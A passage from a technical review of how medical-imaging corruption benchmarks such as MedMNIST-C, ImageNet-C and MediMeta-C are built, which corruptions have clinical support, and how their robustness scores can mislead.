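Olsson and colleagues first used the standard motion function in TorchIO, a software library, which simulates random movement in much the same way as ROOD-MRI. The real scans had distinct ripples near the surface of the brain, while the simulated ones looked more blurred and had fainter ripples. They then changed the function to imitate evenly spaced nods and made the ripples run in the direction expected from the scanner. The new simulated scans looked closer to the real ones.

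The change also brought the simulation's effect on segmentation closer to that of real movement. When six programs outlined the outer layer of the brain in all the scans, the Dice scores for the standard simulation differed from those for real movement by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.03 for the modified one. The standard simulation seems to have lowered the scores more than real movement did. An error of 0.15 is large for a benchmark, since random motion lowered the score of ROOD-MRI's main network by between 0.10 and 0.21.

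The standard version was closer to the real scans on average signal-to-noise ratio, however. Its average was 0.2 above theirs, while the modified version's was 0.7 below. Real movement also produced a wider range of image quality than either simulation, because people nodded differently. Volunteers who nod on cue may not move like patients who are in pain or confused.

### What a better reader study would look like

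Olsson and colleagues used software measurements rather than clinicians blinded to which images were real. Researchers who generate entire medical images with AI have run blinded tests, often called visual Turing tests. In *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis*, ten radiologists with different levels of experience looked at 150 real and 150 synthetic CT images in random order. The researchers used the synthetic images as the software produced them, without picking the most convincing ones.

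Experts asked to tell real images from synthetic ones tend to call too many synthetic. *Enhanced Magnetic Resonance Image Synthesis with Contrast-Aware Generative Adversarial Networks* reduces this bias by showing six images at a time, three real and three synthetic, and requiring the expert to mark three of each. Experts could also explain how they recognized a synthetic image.

The same design would work for corruptions. For example, pathologists could look at equal numbers of real and simulated bubbles and say which were which. If they were right about half the time, the simulation would be hard to tell from the real fault. Their comments would help designers fix unconvincing simulations. None of the corruption benchmarks covered here has published such a test.

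### Can a clinician still use the image?

Asking clinicians to rate image quality is easier than asking them to make a diagnosis, but the two tasks can give different answers. Platiša, Van Brantegem and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Influence of study design on digital pathology image quality evaluation*. They showed six veterinary pathologists images of tissue from dogs and a foal, altered with blur, noise, JPEG compression and small changes in colour and gamma.

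In one experiment, the pathologists rated each image and then marked any inclusion bodies, which are clumps that some viruses leave inside cells. In two others, they only judged quality or compared pairs of images. The ratings from these two did not always rank the alterations in the same order as the pathologists' success at finding inclusion bodies did. The ratings from the first experiment matched that success more closely, perhaps because the pathologists were thinking about the task.

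The study was small, and Platiša and colleagues warn against firm conclusions, but it suggests that benchmark designers should ask experts to make diagnoses from the images as well as judge whether they look usable. In earlier work by the same group, pathologists were less critical of image quality than image-processing specialists, so a benchmark designer may reject an image that a pathologist would accept.

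Platiša and colleagues chose settings that would be subtle but noticeable. Their noise had a standard deviation of 10 shades of grey. The mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is about twice as strong, at roughly 20 shades.

Models and clinicians can also tolerate different amounts of corruption. The prostate cancer network that Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues tested missed tumours under blur that pathologists still tolerated. *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning* found that a network tolerated more compression than pathologists did with JPEG2000, a format related to JPEG. Pathologists who had to tell lymphocytes (a type of white blood cell) from other cells accepted compression down to about 7% of the original file size. The network's F score barely changed down to 5%, but fell from 0.89 to 0.2 with stronger compression.

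The pathologists' limit corresponded to a PSNR of 30 dB. The mildest JPEG level in ImageNet-C, level 1, is already worse, with a PSNR of 28.1 dB on everyday photographs. This comparison is rough because the images and compression methods differ, but it is a reason to check whether pathologists can read images even at level 1.

### How often do faults occur in X-ray departments?

The best counts of faults come from X-ray departments. Radiographers check each image immediately after taking it and repeat it if the quality is too low. Many digital systems require them to choose a reason for the repeat from a list before they can continue.

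*Reject rate analysis in digital radiography* (Atkinson, Neep and Starkey, 2019) analysed 90,298 images from an Australian emergency department. *Digital radiography reject analysis* (Bantas, Sweeney and Mdletshe, 2023) analysed 76,325 images from two departments in New Zealand. Radiographers rejected about 9% of the images in the Australian department, and about 8% and 6% in the two New Zealand departments. The table shows the percentage of rejected images for each reason.

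| Reason | Australia, emergency | New Zealand, emergency and inpatients | New Zealand, outpatients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positioning | 49 | 79.4 | 77.3 |
| Anatomy cut off or beam badly framed | 21 | 4.7 | Not on the list |
| Artefact | 8 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Patient movement | 5 | 5.8 | 10.5 |
| Wrong exposure | 5 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Shallow breath | 2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Positioning and framing errors account for at least 70% of rejected images in all three departments. Movement and wrong exposure, the closest matches to the usual blur, noise and brightness corruptions, together account for about 10% to 15% of rejects. In the Australian department, fewer than 1 in 100 of all images were rejected for these two reasons.

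These figures count only faults bad enough for a repeat. Mild noise or blur may be much more common, but the radiographer accepts the image and no one records the fault. The lists also have no entry for noise. A radiographer would probably record a noisy image as under-exposed, because too few X-rays reached the detector.

The causes of rejected X-rays vary widely between places. The review *Suboptimal Chest Radiography and Artificial Intelligence* describes a Nigerian audit by Sadiq and colleagues in which staff rejected 37% of chest X-rays. Under-exposure caused 36% of rejections, over-exposure 24% and clipped anatomy 22%. In the Australian department, over-exposure caused only 17 of more than 8,500 rejections.

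Equipment may explain part of this difference. Exposure errors were the main reason for rejecting film X-rays, whereas digital systems can often make an over-exposed image acceptable. A benchmark that brightens X-rays as often as it darkens them may therefore suit some hospitals much better than others.

Frequency also depends on the examination. Atkinson and colleagues found that radiographers rejected 5% of standard front-view chest X-rays taken with a fixed upright detector, but 17% of those taken from the front with a movable wireless detector. The second set-up makes it harder to line up the patient, detector and X-ray tube.

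### Which corruptions have clinical support?

The table combines the audits with the other clinical evidence.

| Corruption | Evidence that the fault occurs | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 5–11% of rejected X-rays in Australia and New Zealand; a very common cause of poor brain MRI | A simple smear lacks the ripples of real MRI movement |
| Noise | Under-exposure caused 5% of rejections in Australia and 36% in Nigeria | Few records of noise itself |
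| Brightness | Over-exposure caused 0.2% of rejections in Australia and 24% in Nigeria | Digital systems correct much of it |
| JPEG compression | Standard in many slide scanners | Benchmark settings may be far too strong |
| Dark spots, fingerprints and stray cells on slides | Common, according to pathologists | No counts |
| Threads on slides | Occasional | No counts |
| Snow and frost | None | No plausible cause |

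Movement is the best-supported corruption, since both audits and MRI research identify it as a real problem. Olsson and colleagues note that research scans often contain less movement than ordinary clinical ones, so a clean test set from a research project may make a model look safer than it is. Adding movement is a sensible correction.

Slide images do get compressed, but usually only mildly. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues say that many slide scanners save images at a JPEG quality of about 80, where higher is better. Their network's F1 score stayed above 0.95 down to a quality of 15, then fell sharply. The ImageNet-C settings run from 25 to 7, so even the mildest compresses images much more than scanners normally do. A benchmark for slides could use levels between 80 and 50 to represent routine files and keep the lower levels as a stress test.

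Evidence about which faults on the slide itself are realistic comes more from experience than from measurement. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues say dark spots are probably the most common artefact in digital pathology, and they also describe stray squamous cells and greasy fingerprints as common. MedMNIST-C's corruptions for tissue slides include stain deposits and bubbles but not fingerprints or stray cells. Both would be fairly easy to add, because Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues made their versions from pieces of routine slides.

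The rejection audits cover only X-rays. For CT, ultrasound, OCT, endoscopy and skin photography, designers now rely mainly on descriptions of possible faults. Comparable counts would help them choose corruptions.

### Common faults that the suites leave out

None of the 13 corruptions in the MedMNIST-C list for chest X-rays represents bad positioning, the main reason for rejection in Australia and New Zealand. MedQ-Deg rotates and shifts images, which it describes as patient movement or misalignment. But rotating a finished image doesn't change which parts of the body overlap. When a patient's chest is turned to one side, the heart and ribs overlap differently, and some parts of the lung may be hidden behind them.

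A flat X-ray doesn't contain the information needed to show the body from another angle. Benchmark designers could compute artificial X-rays from CT scans, with the body at various angles, or collect rejected images from hospitals. Either would take more work than applying a filter, and the rejected images would also need expert labels.

Clipped anatomy is much easier to imitate, because a script only has to crop the image, but cropping can make the label wrong. Fluid around the lungs often collects at the bottom of the chest, so cutting off that area could remove the only sign of disease. If the image is still labelled as showing fluid, the benchmark will penalise a model for missing something that is not in the picture. A shallow breath can cause a similar problem by making healthy lungs look denser.

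Foreign objects are another gap. The "artefact" category in the X-ray audits probably includes some, such as jewellery or clothing, but the audits do not separate them from other artefacts. Designers could copy foreign objects from real images and paste them in, as pathology researchers have done with threads and dust. They would have to avoid covering the area the diagnosis depends on.

Most suites also leave out combinations of faults, which seem to be normal on pathology slides. They probably occur in X-rays too, since a patient in pain may move, breathe badly and be hard to position. But the software in the X-ray audits records only one reason for each rejected image, so the audits can't show how often faults occur together.

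### Would the model ever receive the image?

In the Australian department, rejected X-rays did not go to the radiologist, so a model that reads the same images as the radiologist would not receive them either. If a corruption is so severe that a radiographer would always repeat the X-ray, the model's score on it is weak evidence of how well the model would work in that department.

This argument is strongest where staff check every image and can easily take another. It is weaker for skin photographs that patients take at home, or for a patient too ill to have the X-ray again. A model might also run on the X-ray machine before the radiographer's check, for example to warn of an urgent finding.

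Even careful departments don't apply a single standard for rejecting images. Among the 20 busiest radiographers in the Australian audit, rejection rates ranged from 5% to 17%. Some may have done harder examinations, but some probably also accepted images that a colleague would have repeated. Atkinson and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists accepted half of the images that radiographers had rejected for poor positioning. Rejected images are therefore sometimes still useful for diagnosis, and a severely corrupted image may still be readable.

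Liu and colleagues argue that degraded images are a particular problem in smaller clinics and places with few resources, which may lack advanced equipment. The high rejection rate in Nigeria is consistent with this, although it also shows that staff there were checking their images. Severe corruptions matter most in places where nobody checks. Poor images there go straight to the reader, and a rejection audit cannot count them.

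## What do the robustness scores measure, and when do they mislead?

Some robustness scores measure how often a model makes mistakes on corrupted images, while others measure how much worse it does on corrupted images than on clean ones. A model can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other, and small choices in the calculation can change which model ranks first.

### The scores in use

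| Score | Calculation | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Mean corrupted error | Average the error over all corruptions and levels | PatchCamelyon-C, LocalTCT-C |
| Normalised error | Divide the error on each corruption by AlexNet's | ImageNet-C, MedMNIST-C, OmniCE |
| Relative error as a difference | Subtract the clean error, then divide by AlexNet's increase | ImageNet-C, MedMNIST-C |
| Relative error as a ratio | Divide the corrupted error by the clean error | PatchCamelyon-C, LocalTCT-C, OmniCE |
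| Share retained | Divide the corrupted score by the clean score | The ZACH-ViT study |

Any of these can use balanced error instead of plain error, as MedMNIST-C does.

The same abbreviation can stand for different calculations, so comparing numbers from two papers requires checking their formulas. In ImageNet-C, CE is the error divided by AlexNet's, but Zhang and colleagues use CE for the plain average error. ImageNet-C's mCE is an average over all corruptions, while Huang and colleagues use mCE for the normalised error under a single corruption.

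The score in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* is close to mean accuracy on corrupted images, although the paper describes it as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged. An image that the model already misclassifies when clean therefore lowers the score, even if corruption doesn't change the prediction.

### A better model can have a worse ratio

The table shows results for four networks on PatchCamelyon-C. The clean error, corrupted error and ratio come from Zhang and colleagues, and the other two columns are calculated from the clean and corrupted errors. Errors are in percent.

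| Network | Clean error | Corrupted error | Increase in points | Ratio | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 14.94 | 26.87 | 11.93 | 1.80 | 86.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.68 | 26.60 | 16.92 | 2.75 | 81.3% |
| ResNet50 | 12.54 | 28.84 | 16.30 | 2.30 | 81.4% |
| EfficientNetB7 | 10.39 | 24.89 | 14.50 | 2.39 | 83.8% |

Of the ten networks in the study, AlexNet has the best ratio and MobileNetV2 the worst. Yet MobileNetV2 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images and slightly fewer on corrupted ones. Its ratio is high mainly because its clean error, the denominator, is low.

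The difference also favours AlexNet in this pair, but the two relative scores don't always agree. EfficientNetB7 had a lower clean error, a lower corrupted error and a smaller increase from one to the other than ResNet50, so only the ratio favours ResNet50.

For a hospital, the expected total error is more useful. If a share $q$ of its images were as badly corrupted as the average benchmark image, the total error would be

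$$(1-q)\,E_{\text{clean}} + q\,E_{\text{corrupted}}$$

MobileNetV2 beats AlexNet for every value of $q$. ResNet50 beats AlexNet only if fewer than about 55% of the images are corrupted.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that newer convolutional networks are much less robust than AlexNet, though they do about as well on corrupted images. An early version of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), similarly describes the relative scores as a decline in robustness from AlexNet to ResNet. In both cases, the newer networks had improved more on clean images than on corrupted ones, which is a shortcoming but doesn't make AlexNet the safer choice.

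Relative scores are still useful for judging how far a clean test overstates performance on corrupted images. MobileNetV2 was right on 90% of clean images but only 73% of corrupted ones.

### Averages of ratios

The relative score in MedMNIST-C, rBE, is an average of ratios, one for each corruption. The table compares rBE with a single ratio of the average losses, calculated from Di Salvo and colleagues' results.

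| Network | Average loss in points | Loss as % of AlexNet's | rBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 15.8 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG16 | 14.6 | 92 | 114 |
| ResNet50 | 19.2 | 122 | 166 |
| DenseNet121 | 20.4 | 129 | 148 |
| ViT-B/16 | 6.9 | 44 | 60 |

VGG16 loses fewer points on average than AlexNet but has a worse rBE. The same is true of ResNet50 compared with DenseNet121, and Di Salvo and colleagues call ResNet50 the least robust network.

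A model can lose less accuracy than AlexNet on average and still get a worse relative score. Suppose AlexNet loses 30 points under noise and 1 point under JPEG compression, while another model loses 25 and 3. The other model's average loss is 14 points, compared with 15.5 for AlexNet. But its losses are 83% and 300% of AlexNet's, which average 192%. The 2-point gap under JPEG compression affects the score more than the 5-point gap under noise because each gap is divided by AlexNet's loss, which is only 1 point for JPEG compression.

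The ratio is undefined when AlexNet loses nothing, because the calculation divides by zero. If AlexNet gains half a point from a mild contrast change, a model that loses 1 point has a ratio of −200%, which improves the model's average. Dividing the model's total loss by AlexNet's total loss avoids most of these problems, and gives 28/31, or 90%, in the example above.

### The choice of baseline

Dividing by AlexNet's error also makes mistakes count more under some corruptions than others. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's errors on ImageNet-C, which are much lower under brightness changes than under impulse noise. Reducing a model's error by 5 percentage points lowers its corruption error by 8.9 points under brightness changes, but by only 5.4 under impulse noise.

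Another baseline would have other weights, and could reverse a ranking. The numbers below are invented error rates in percent.

| Invented example | Noise | Blur | Average | Score with baseline 1 | Score with baseline 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1 | 40 | 80 | 60 | 100 | – |
| Baseline 2 | 60 | 40 | 50 | – | 100 |
| Model A | 20 | 40 | 30 | 50 | 67 |
| Model B | 30 | 28 | 29 | 55 | 60 |

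Model A wins with the first baseline and Model B with the second. This matters because researchers do change the baseline. *PDE+* (2023), which tests a training method on small colour photographs, divides by ResNet-18's errors and still calls the result mCE.

A shared baseline is harder to keep with medical benchmarks. Researchers using ImageNet-C can copy one published list of AlexNet errors. MedMNIST-C needs an AlexNet for each of its 12 datasets, and a team working at another image size would have to train its own. Shehu et al. and Mouton et al. avoided the problem by reporting accuracy or balanced accuracy directly. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the plain average error and the mCE, so readers can see whether the baseline affects the ranking.

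### The mix of corruptions

Every average also depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes. In MedMNIST-C, JPEG compression is one of six corruptions for OCT images and one of 15 for skin images. If compression raised a model's error by 30 points on both image types and the other corruptions had no effect, the average error would rise by 5 points on OCT and 2 points on skin. The model would seem less robust on OCT even though compression did equal harm to both.

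JPEG compression makes up 17% of the OCT score and 7% of the skin score. It is one of two digital corruptions in both datasets. Averaging within each corruption category first, and then across categories, would bring its shares closer, to 12.5% and 10%.

Similar corruptions can also dominate a score. The skin list has four kinds of noise, so a model that copes well with noise gains on more than a quarter of the list. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured how far corruptions duplicate one another. For two corruptions, such as noise and blur, they train three copies of a network: one partly on noisy images, one partly on blurred images and one on clean images only. They then check how much each kind of training helps with the other corruption. If $R$ is the share of clean accuracy that a network retains, the overlap is

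$$O = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{\text{blur}}^{\text{noise-trained}} - R_{\text{blur}}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{\text{blur}}^{\text{blur-trained}} - R_{\text{blur}}^{\text{standard}}} + \frac{R_{\text{noise}}^{\text{blur-trained}} - R_{\text{noise}}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{\text{noise}}^{\text{noise-trained}} - R_{\text{noise}}^{\text{standard}}}\right)\right\}$$

Suppose a standard network retains 70% of its accuracy under blur. Training on blur raises this to 90%, and training on noise raises it to 80%. The first fraction is the 10-point gain from noise training divided by the 20-point gain from blur training, or 0.5. If the second fraction is also 0.5, the overlap is 0.5. Identical corruptions have an overlap of 1.

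On everyday photographs, ImageNet-C's noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG corruptions overlapped substantially. Laugros and colleagues then compared a standard ResNet-50 with versions trained to be more robust. The table gives each model's error as a percentage of AlexNet's. The first group contains the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation, and the second contains the other seven ImageNet-C corruptions. The last two columns show results for new corruptions that did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. One paints over the edge of the picture, and the other covers a random square.

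| Training | First group | Second group | Painted edge | Covered square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All three methods helped more with the first group than with the second. ANT, which trains on specially chosen noise, and DeepAugment, which alters images with a neural network, made the model worse on the painted edge and the covered square. A good ImageNet-C score therefore did not mean the model could handle a partly hidden image. This is a concern for skin photographs with dark corners and X-rays with a metal object in the way.

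Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none of the others. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also uses the overlap score to build benchmarks. The method would be practical for small medical images. For the skin list, it would require training 16 networks, one for each corruption plus a standard one. But a list without overlap may not be realistic. If a clinic's photographs are usually blurred and almost never noisy, blur should count for more than noise.

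### Balanced scores and the decision rule

Balanced error gives a few rare cases a lot of influence. The skin dataset in MedMNIST has 2,005 test images in seven classes, including 1,341 moles and only 23 dermatofibromas (small, harmless skin lumps). Classifying one more dermatofibroma correctly raises balanced accuracy by 0.62 percentage points, compared with 0.01 for one more mole. Small differences in balanced error may therefore come from a few images.

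The score also depends on how a model turns its output into a decision. A standard classifier picks the class with the highest output, which favours common classes. Shehu and colleagues also tried a balanced rule that corrects for how common each class was in the training images. The table shows how the same trained LiteMed-ViT models did on clean skin images under each rule.

| Result on clean skin images | Standard rule | Balanced rule |
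|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 42.5% | 55.7% |
| Melanomas found | 31% | 56% |
| Moles correctly identified | 95% | 80% |

The balanced rule raised balanced accuracy by 13 points without further training and lowered plain accuracy by about 5 points. If one team uses the balanced rule and another doesn't, the difference between their balanced errors mostly reflects the rule. Shehu and colleagues therefore compared models only under the same rule.

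The choice of rule also affected the robustness results. Under the standard rule, LiteMed-ViT and SqueezeNet, another small network, were about equally accurate on corrupted skin images (71.7% and 70.8%). Under the balanced rule, LiteMed-ViT led 64.0% to 60.0%.

### Does confidence fall as damage increases?

Zhang and colleagues also score a model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen class. They assume that confidence should fall as an image gets worse. Their corruption error of confidence (CEC) counts the pairs of corruption levels where the model is more confident on the more damaged image.

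Suppose a model's confidence in one slide image is 0.95 when the image is clean, then 0.90, 0.92, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.60 at blur levels 1 to 5. The confidence rises from level 1 to level 2 and from level 3 to level 4. The six values form 15 pairs, and these two are in the wrong order, so the error is 2/15, or 13%. Random sequences would average 50%.

The paper's formula divides the number of misordered pairs by 10, which is correct for five values, but the sequence has six values including the clean image, and therefore 15 pairs. With this formula, the example scores 20% and a random sequence averages 75%. The published averages range from 36% to 54%, and Zhang and colleagues interpret this as nearly half of all confidence values being in the wrong order. If their code follows the printed formula, the true share of misordered pairs is about 24% to 36%.

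The CEC also leaves out some important information:

- **Size:** a rise from 0.950 to 0.951 counts as much as a rise from 0.55 to 0.95.
- **Correctness:** a model that is wrong at every level can have a perfect score if its confidence keeps falling.
- **Need:** if mild blur leaves the diagnosis clear, there is no reason for confidence to fall.

A model with a good CEC can also be poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. If confidence falls from 0.99 to 0.94 while accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, every pair is in the right order, but the confidence is far too high.

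Zhang and colleagues suggest that networks with more robust predictions have less reliable confidence. In their table, the correlation between the ratio score and the CEC is about −0.67 across ten networks on PatchCamelyon, but only −0.18 across 13 networks on LocalTCT. The ratio also favours networks with high clean error, so these correlations are weak evidence of a real trade-off.

### Training on the test corruptions

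A model can also score well because it was trained on the test corruptions. Di Salvo and colleagues trained a ResNet18 using the MedMNIST-C corruptions for augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images to make them more varied. They compared this with three general augmentation methods. CutMix swaps patches between images, MixUp blends two images and their labels, and RandAugment applies random changes to properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness.

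They tested their own method twice. In one test, the network trained on all the corruptions in the benchmark. In the other, they left one category at a time out of training, such as blur, and tested the network on it. Without augmentation, the average AUC on corrupted images was 84.1. The table shows the gains in points. The averages cover all 12 datasets for RandAugment and the targeted method, but only 11 for CutMix and MixUp, which do not suit the chest X-rays with several labels per image.

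| Training method | Average gain | Skin | Colon tissue | Kidney cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 1.0 | −0.7 | −1.5 | 0.4 |
| MixUp | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| RandAugment | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Targeted, test category left out | 4.0 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Targeted, all corruptions | 9.2 | 16.3 | 7.2 | 9.3 |

More than half of the 9.2-point gain disappeared when the network was tested on a category of corruption it had not trained on, leaving a gain about the same as RandAugment's. On kidney cells, almost all of the gain disappeared. The targeted method did better than RandAugment on five datasets, worse on six and equally well on one. Without the skin images, its average would be slightly lower than RandAugment's.

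The comparison was somewhat uneven. RandAugment can change brightness and contrast, which are also test corruptions, whereas the targeted method could not use any corruption from the category being tested. But Di Salvo and colleagues limited RandAugment to one change per image and left out AugMix, which combines several chains of changes, because their own method makes only one change per image.

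Leaving a category out of training does not remove every similar corruption. For X-ray and CT images, gamma correction is in the task-specific category and brightness is in the colour category, so a network trained without the task-specific category may still have trained on brightness changes, which are close to gamma correction.

These results support training on faults that a hospital expects, such as frequent blur from its slide scanner. The results do not show that targeted augmentation prepares a model for unexpected faults better than a general method does. If every developer trains on the MedMNIST-C corruptions, scores will rise, but the benchmark will no longer measure how models handle unfamiliar corruptions.

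The gains are also measured in AUC, unlike the main benchmark's scores. AUC depends only on how a model ranks the images. Suppose a model gives two malignant lesions scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two harmless ones 0.3 and 0.2. If blur halves all four scores, the ranking and the perfect AUC don't change, but both malignant lesions fall below a cutoff of 0.5. A gain in AUC therefore doesn't always mean fewer wrong decisions.

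### Why similar corruptions give flattering results

A robustness score may mislead even when the exact test corruptions are left out of training. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) found that augmentation helps most with corruptions that look similar to it. For example, a photograph overlaid with shifted copies of itself looks motion-blurred, and networks trained on such images did better under motion blur even though they had never seen it in training.

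One study used a neural network's internal representation of images to measure the distance between training alterations and test corruptions. It built 512 training schemes from nine simple alterations and, for each scheme, found the alteration closest to each corruption. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this shortest distance and the test error was above 0.6. Even a small share of similar training images was enough to keep the error low. In a test with impulse noise, the error rose only when almost none of the training images contained that noise.

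Mintun and colleagues then created 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They matched the new set's difficulty to that of ImageNet-C for a network with ordinary training. The table shows ResNet-50's error in percent.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
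| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, scored equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix kept more than half of its advantage over ordinary training, while Patch Gaussian kept only about 1 point. Networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions were not simply harder.

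Training on one corruption can make a model less robust to others. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) cites an earlier finding that training with Gaussian noise improved robustness to that noise but reduced robustness to contrast and fog corruptions.

*Improving Artifact Robustness for CT Deep Learning Models Without Labeled Artifact Images* used abdominal CT scans with uniform noise, 90-degree rotation and simulated ring artefacts. Training on noise and rotation did not help with the rings. The researchers then trained the network on unlabelled ring scans so that its representations of them were hard to tell from those of clean scans. This raised accuracy on ring scans to 77.4%, well above that of a network trained only on clean scans.

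The network was trained on images with the same ring corruption as the test images, though without expert labels for them. Its score therefore shows that it could adapt to a known fault, but doesn't show whether it would cope with a new one. The rings were also fairly strong, with simulated detector errors of up to 10%. According to the paper, real errors are usually within a few percent.

### Do the gains carry over to other hospitals?

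Testing on images from new hospitals avoids the problem of training on the benchmark. Huang and colleagues trained a network on lymph node images from three medical centres and tested it on images from two others. They used AugMix but replaced its general alterations with OmniCE's simulated slide faults. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training method | Network | Centre 4 | Centre 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
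| Ordinary | SE-ResNeXt101 | 75.3 | 57.2 |
| AugMix | SE-ResNeXt101 | 86.6 | 76.9 |
| Random H&E stain changes | SE-ResNeXt101 | 88.0 | 91.6 |
| Earlier targeted augmentation | DenseNet121 | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| AugMix with OmniCE | SE-ResNeXt101 | 94.9 | 92.2 |

OmniCE outperformed standard AugMix by 8.3 percentage points at centre 4 and 15.3 at centre 5. This is stronger evidence for targeted augmentation than the MedMNIST-C gains, because the differences in the test images were real rather than simulated.

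At centre 5, however, random stain changes alone came within 0.6 points of OmniCE, and an earlier method on another network came within 0.1. Most of the benefit there probably came from learning to cope with different stain colours, which doesn't require simulated tears or bubbles. OmniCE had a clearer lead at centre 4, but that was the validation set, and the score there may be slightly too high if the researchers used it to choose their settings.

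### What a report should contain

The most useful results are the unnormalised scores on clean images and on every corruption at every level. Readers can use these to calculate any of the other scores, but cannot recover them from a single average. MedMNIST-C would require 655 scores on corrupted images for each network, which would fit easily in a data file.

Average scores can hide differences between models at individual severity levels. Shehu and colleagues found LiteMed-ViT clearly more accurate than SqueezeNet on skin images at severity level 5, although their averages across levels were about equal.

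A report should also give the variation in results between training runs. Shehu and colleagues trained each model with four random seeds and decided in advance to call two models different only if a statistical test gave $p < 0.05$ and the gap was larger than 1.05 points, the change they had seen when retraining an identical model. Repeated runs do not measure the uncertainty from a small test set, so results on datasets with few patients also need confidence intervals that account for which patients were sampled.

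Some technical details can shift the results as well:

- **When training stopped:** Zhang and colleagues found that the corrupted error rose by one to two points with further training, even though the validation error had levelled off.
- **How the images were stored:** Mintun and colleagues applied corruptions in memory instead of loading compressed files, and warn that this can affect the results, especially for fine-grained corruptions.
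- **Which version of the benchmark was used:** image size and the order of resizing and corruption both matter, as does the decision rule for uneven classes.

A report should list every alteration in the training data, with its strength, and mark those that resemble a test corruption. Shehu and colleagues state that their models never saw corrupted images in training, but for colon tissue they randomly varied brightness, contrast and saturation, which account for five of the 11 test corruptions. If all their models had this training, the comparison between them is still fair, but a model from another study that was trained without it would be at a disadvantage.

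Pre-training makes it harder to tell whether a good score shows robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that large collections of web images already contain blur and JPEG damage, so a model may score well because it was trained on similar images. Developers of medical models pre-trained on web images or hospital archives may be unable to list everything in the training data, but they can name its sources.

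Benchmark designers could help by supplying separate corruptions for training. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) for models that predict quantities such as air pollution from sensor data. They scored models on eight kinds of fault and provided seven related but different kinds for training. They also reported the error on clean data, the error under the worst fault, and the largest relative loss side by side. A medical benchmark could do the same, but its training set shouldn't be patterned on ImageNet-C's four held-back corruptions, which Mintun and colleagues consider too similar to the 15 in the test.

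## How do medical vision-language models cope with corrupted images?

Vision-language models work with both images and text. Some match an image to the closest of several written labels, while others answer questions about it. Researchers have tested both kinds on corrupted medical images, but many did so badly on clean images that their accuracy had little room to fall.

### Models that match images to labels

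The best-known matching model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained it on 400 million everyday images with captions, and it learned to give each image numbers similar to those of its own caption.

To classify a blood cell, a user writes a short description of each possible cell type. The software compares the image's numbers $f_v$ with those of each description $f_t$ by cosine similarity:

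$$S = \frac{f_v \cdot f_t}{\|f_v\|\,\|f_t\|}$$

It then chooses the description with the highest similarity. This is called zero-shot classification, because the model needs no training on the particular task.

Imam and colleagues tested CLIP and three versions for medical images (MedCLIP, BiomedCLIP and UniMedCLIP) on their benchmark, MediMeta-C. It applies seven corruptions (Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation) at five severity levels to five datasets, which makes 175 corrupted test sets. They also tested their own model, RobustMedCLIP, which they trained further on clean images from these datasets. The table shows percent accuracy on clean images, then the average over all corruptions and severity levels.

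| Dataset (classes) | CLIP | MedCLIP | BiomedCLIP | UniMedCLIP | RobustMedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (8) | 17.8 → 18.4 | 13.8 → 12.8 | 8.6 → 8.3 | 11.6 → 14.7 | 80.1 → 42.7 |
| Mammograms (2) | 41.1 → 42.2 | 54.0 → 57.2 | 46.9 → 48.6 | 39.6 → 39.6 | 60.7 → 60.6 |
| Chest X-rays (3) | 37.5 → 37.0 | 41.0 → 38.7 | 37.5 → 38.0 | 37.5 → 38.6 | 60.9 → 50.8 |
| Fundus photographs (2) | 78.3 → 78.8 | 54.1 → 51.9 | 20.9 → 21.0 | 78.9 → 78.7 | 79.4 → 71.6 |
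| Retinal OCT (4) | 24.3 → 24.9 | 36.7 → 29.3 | 20.7 → 22.1 | 24.7 → 25.0 | 67.7 → 48.2 |

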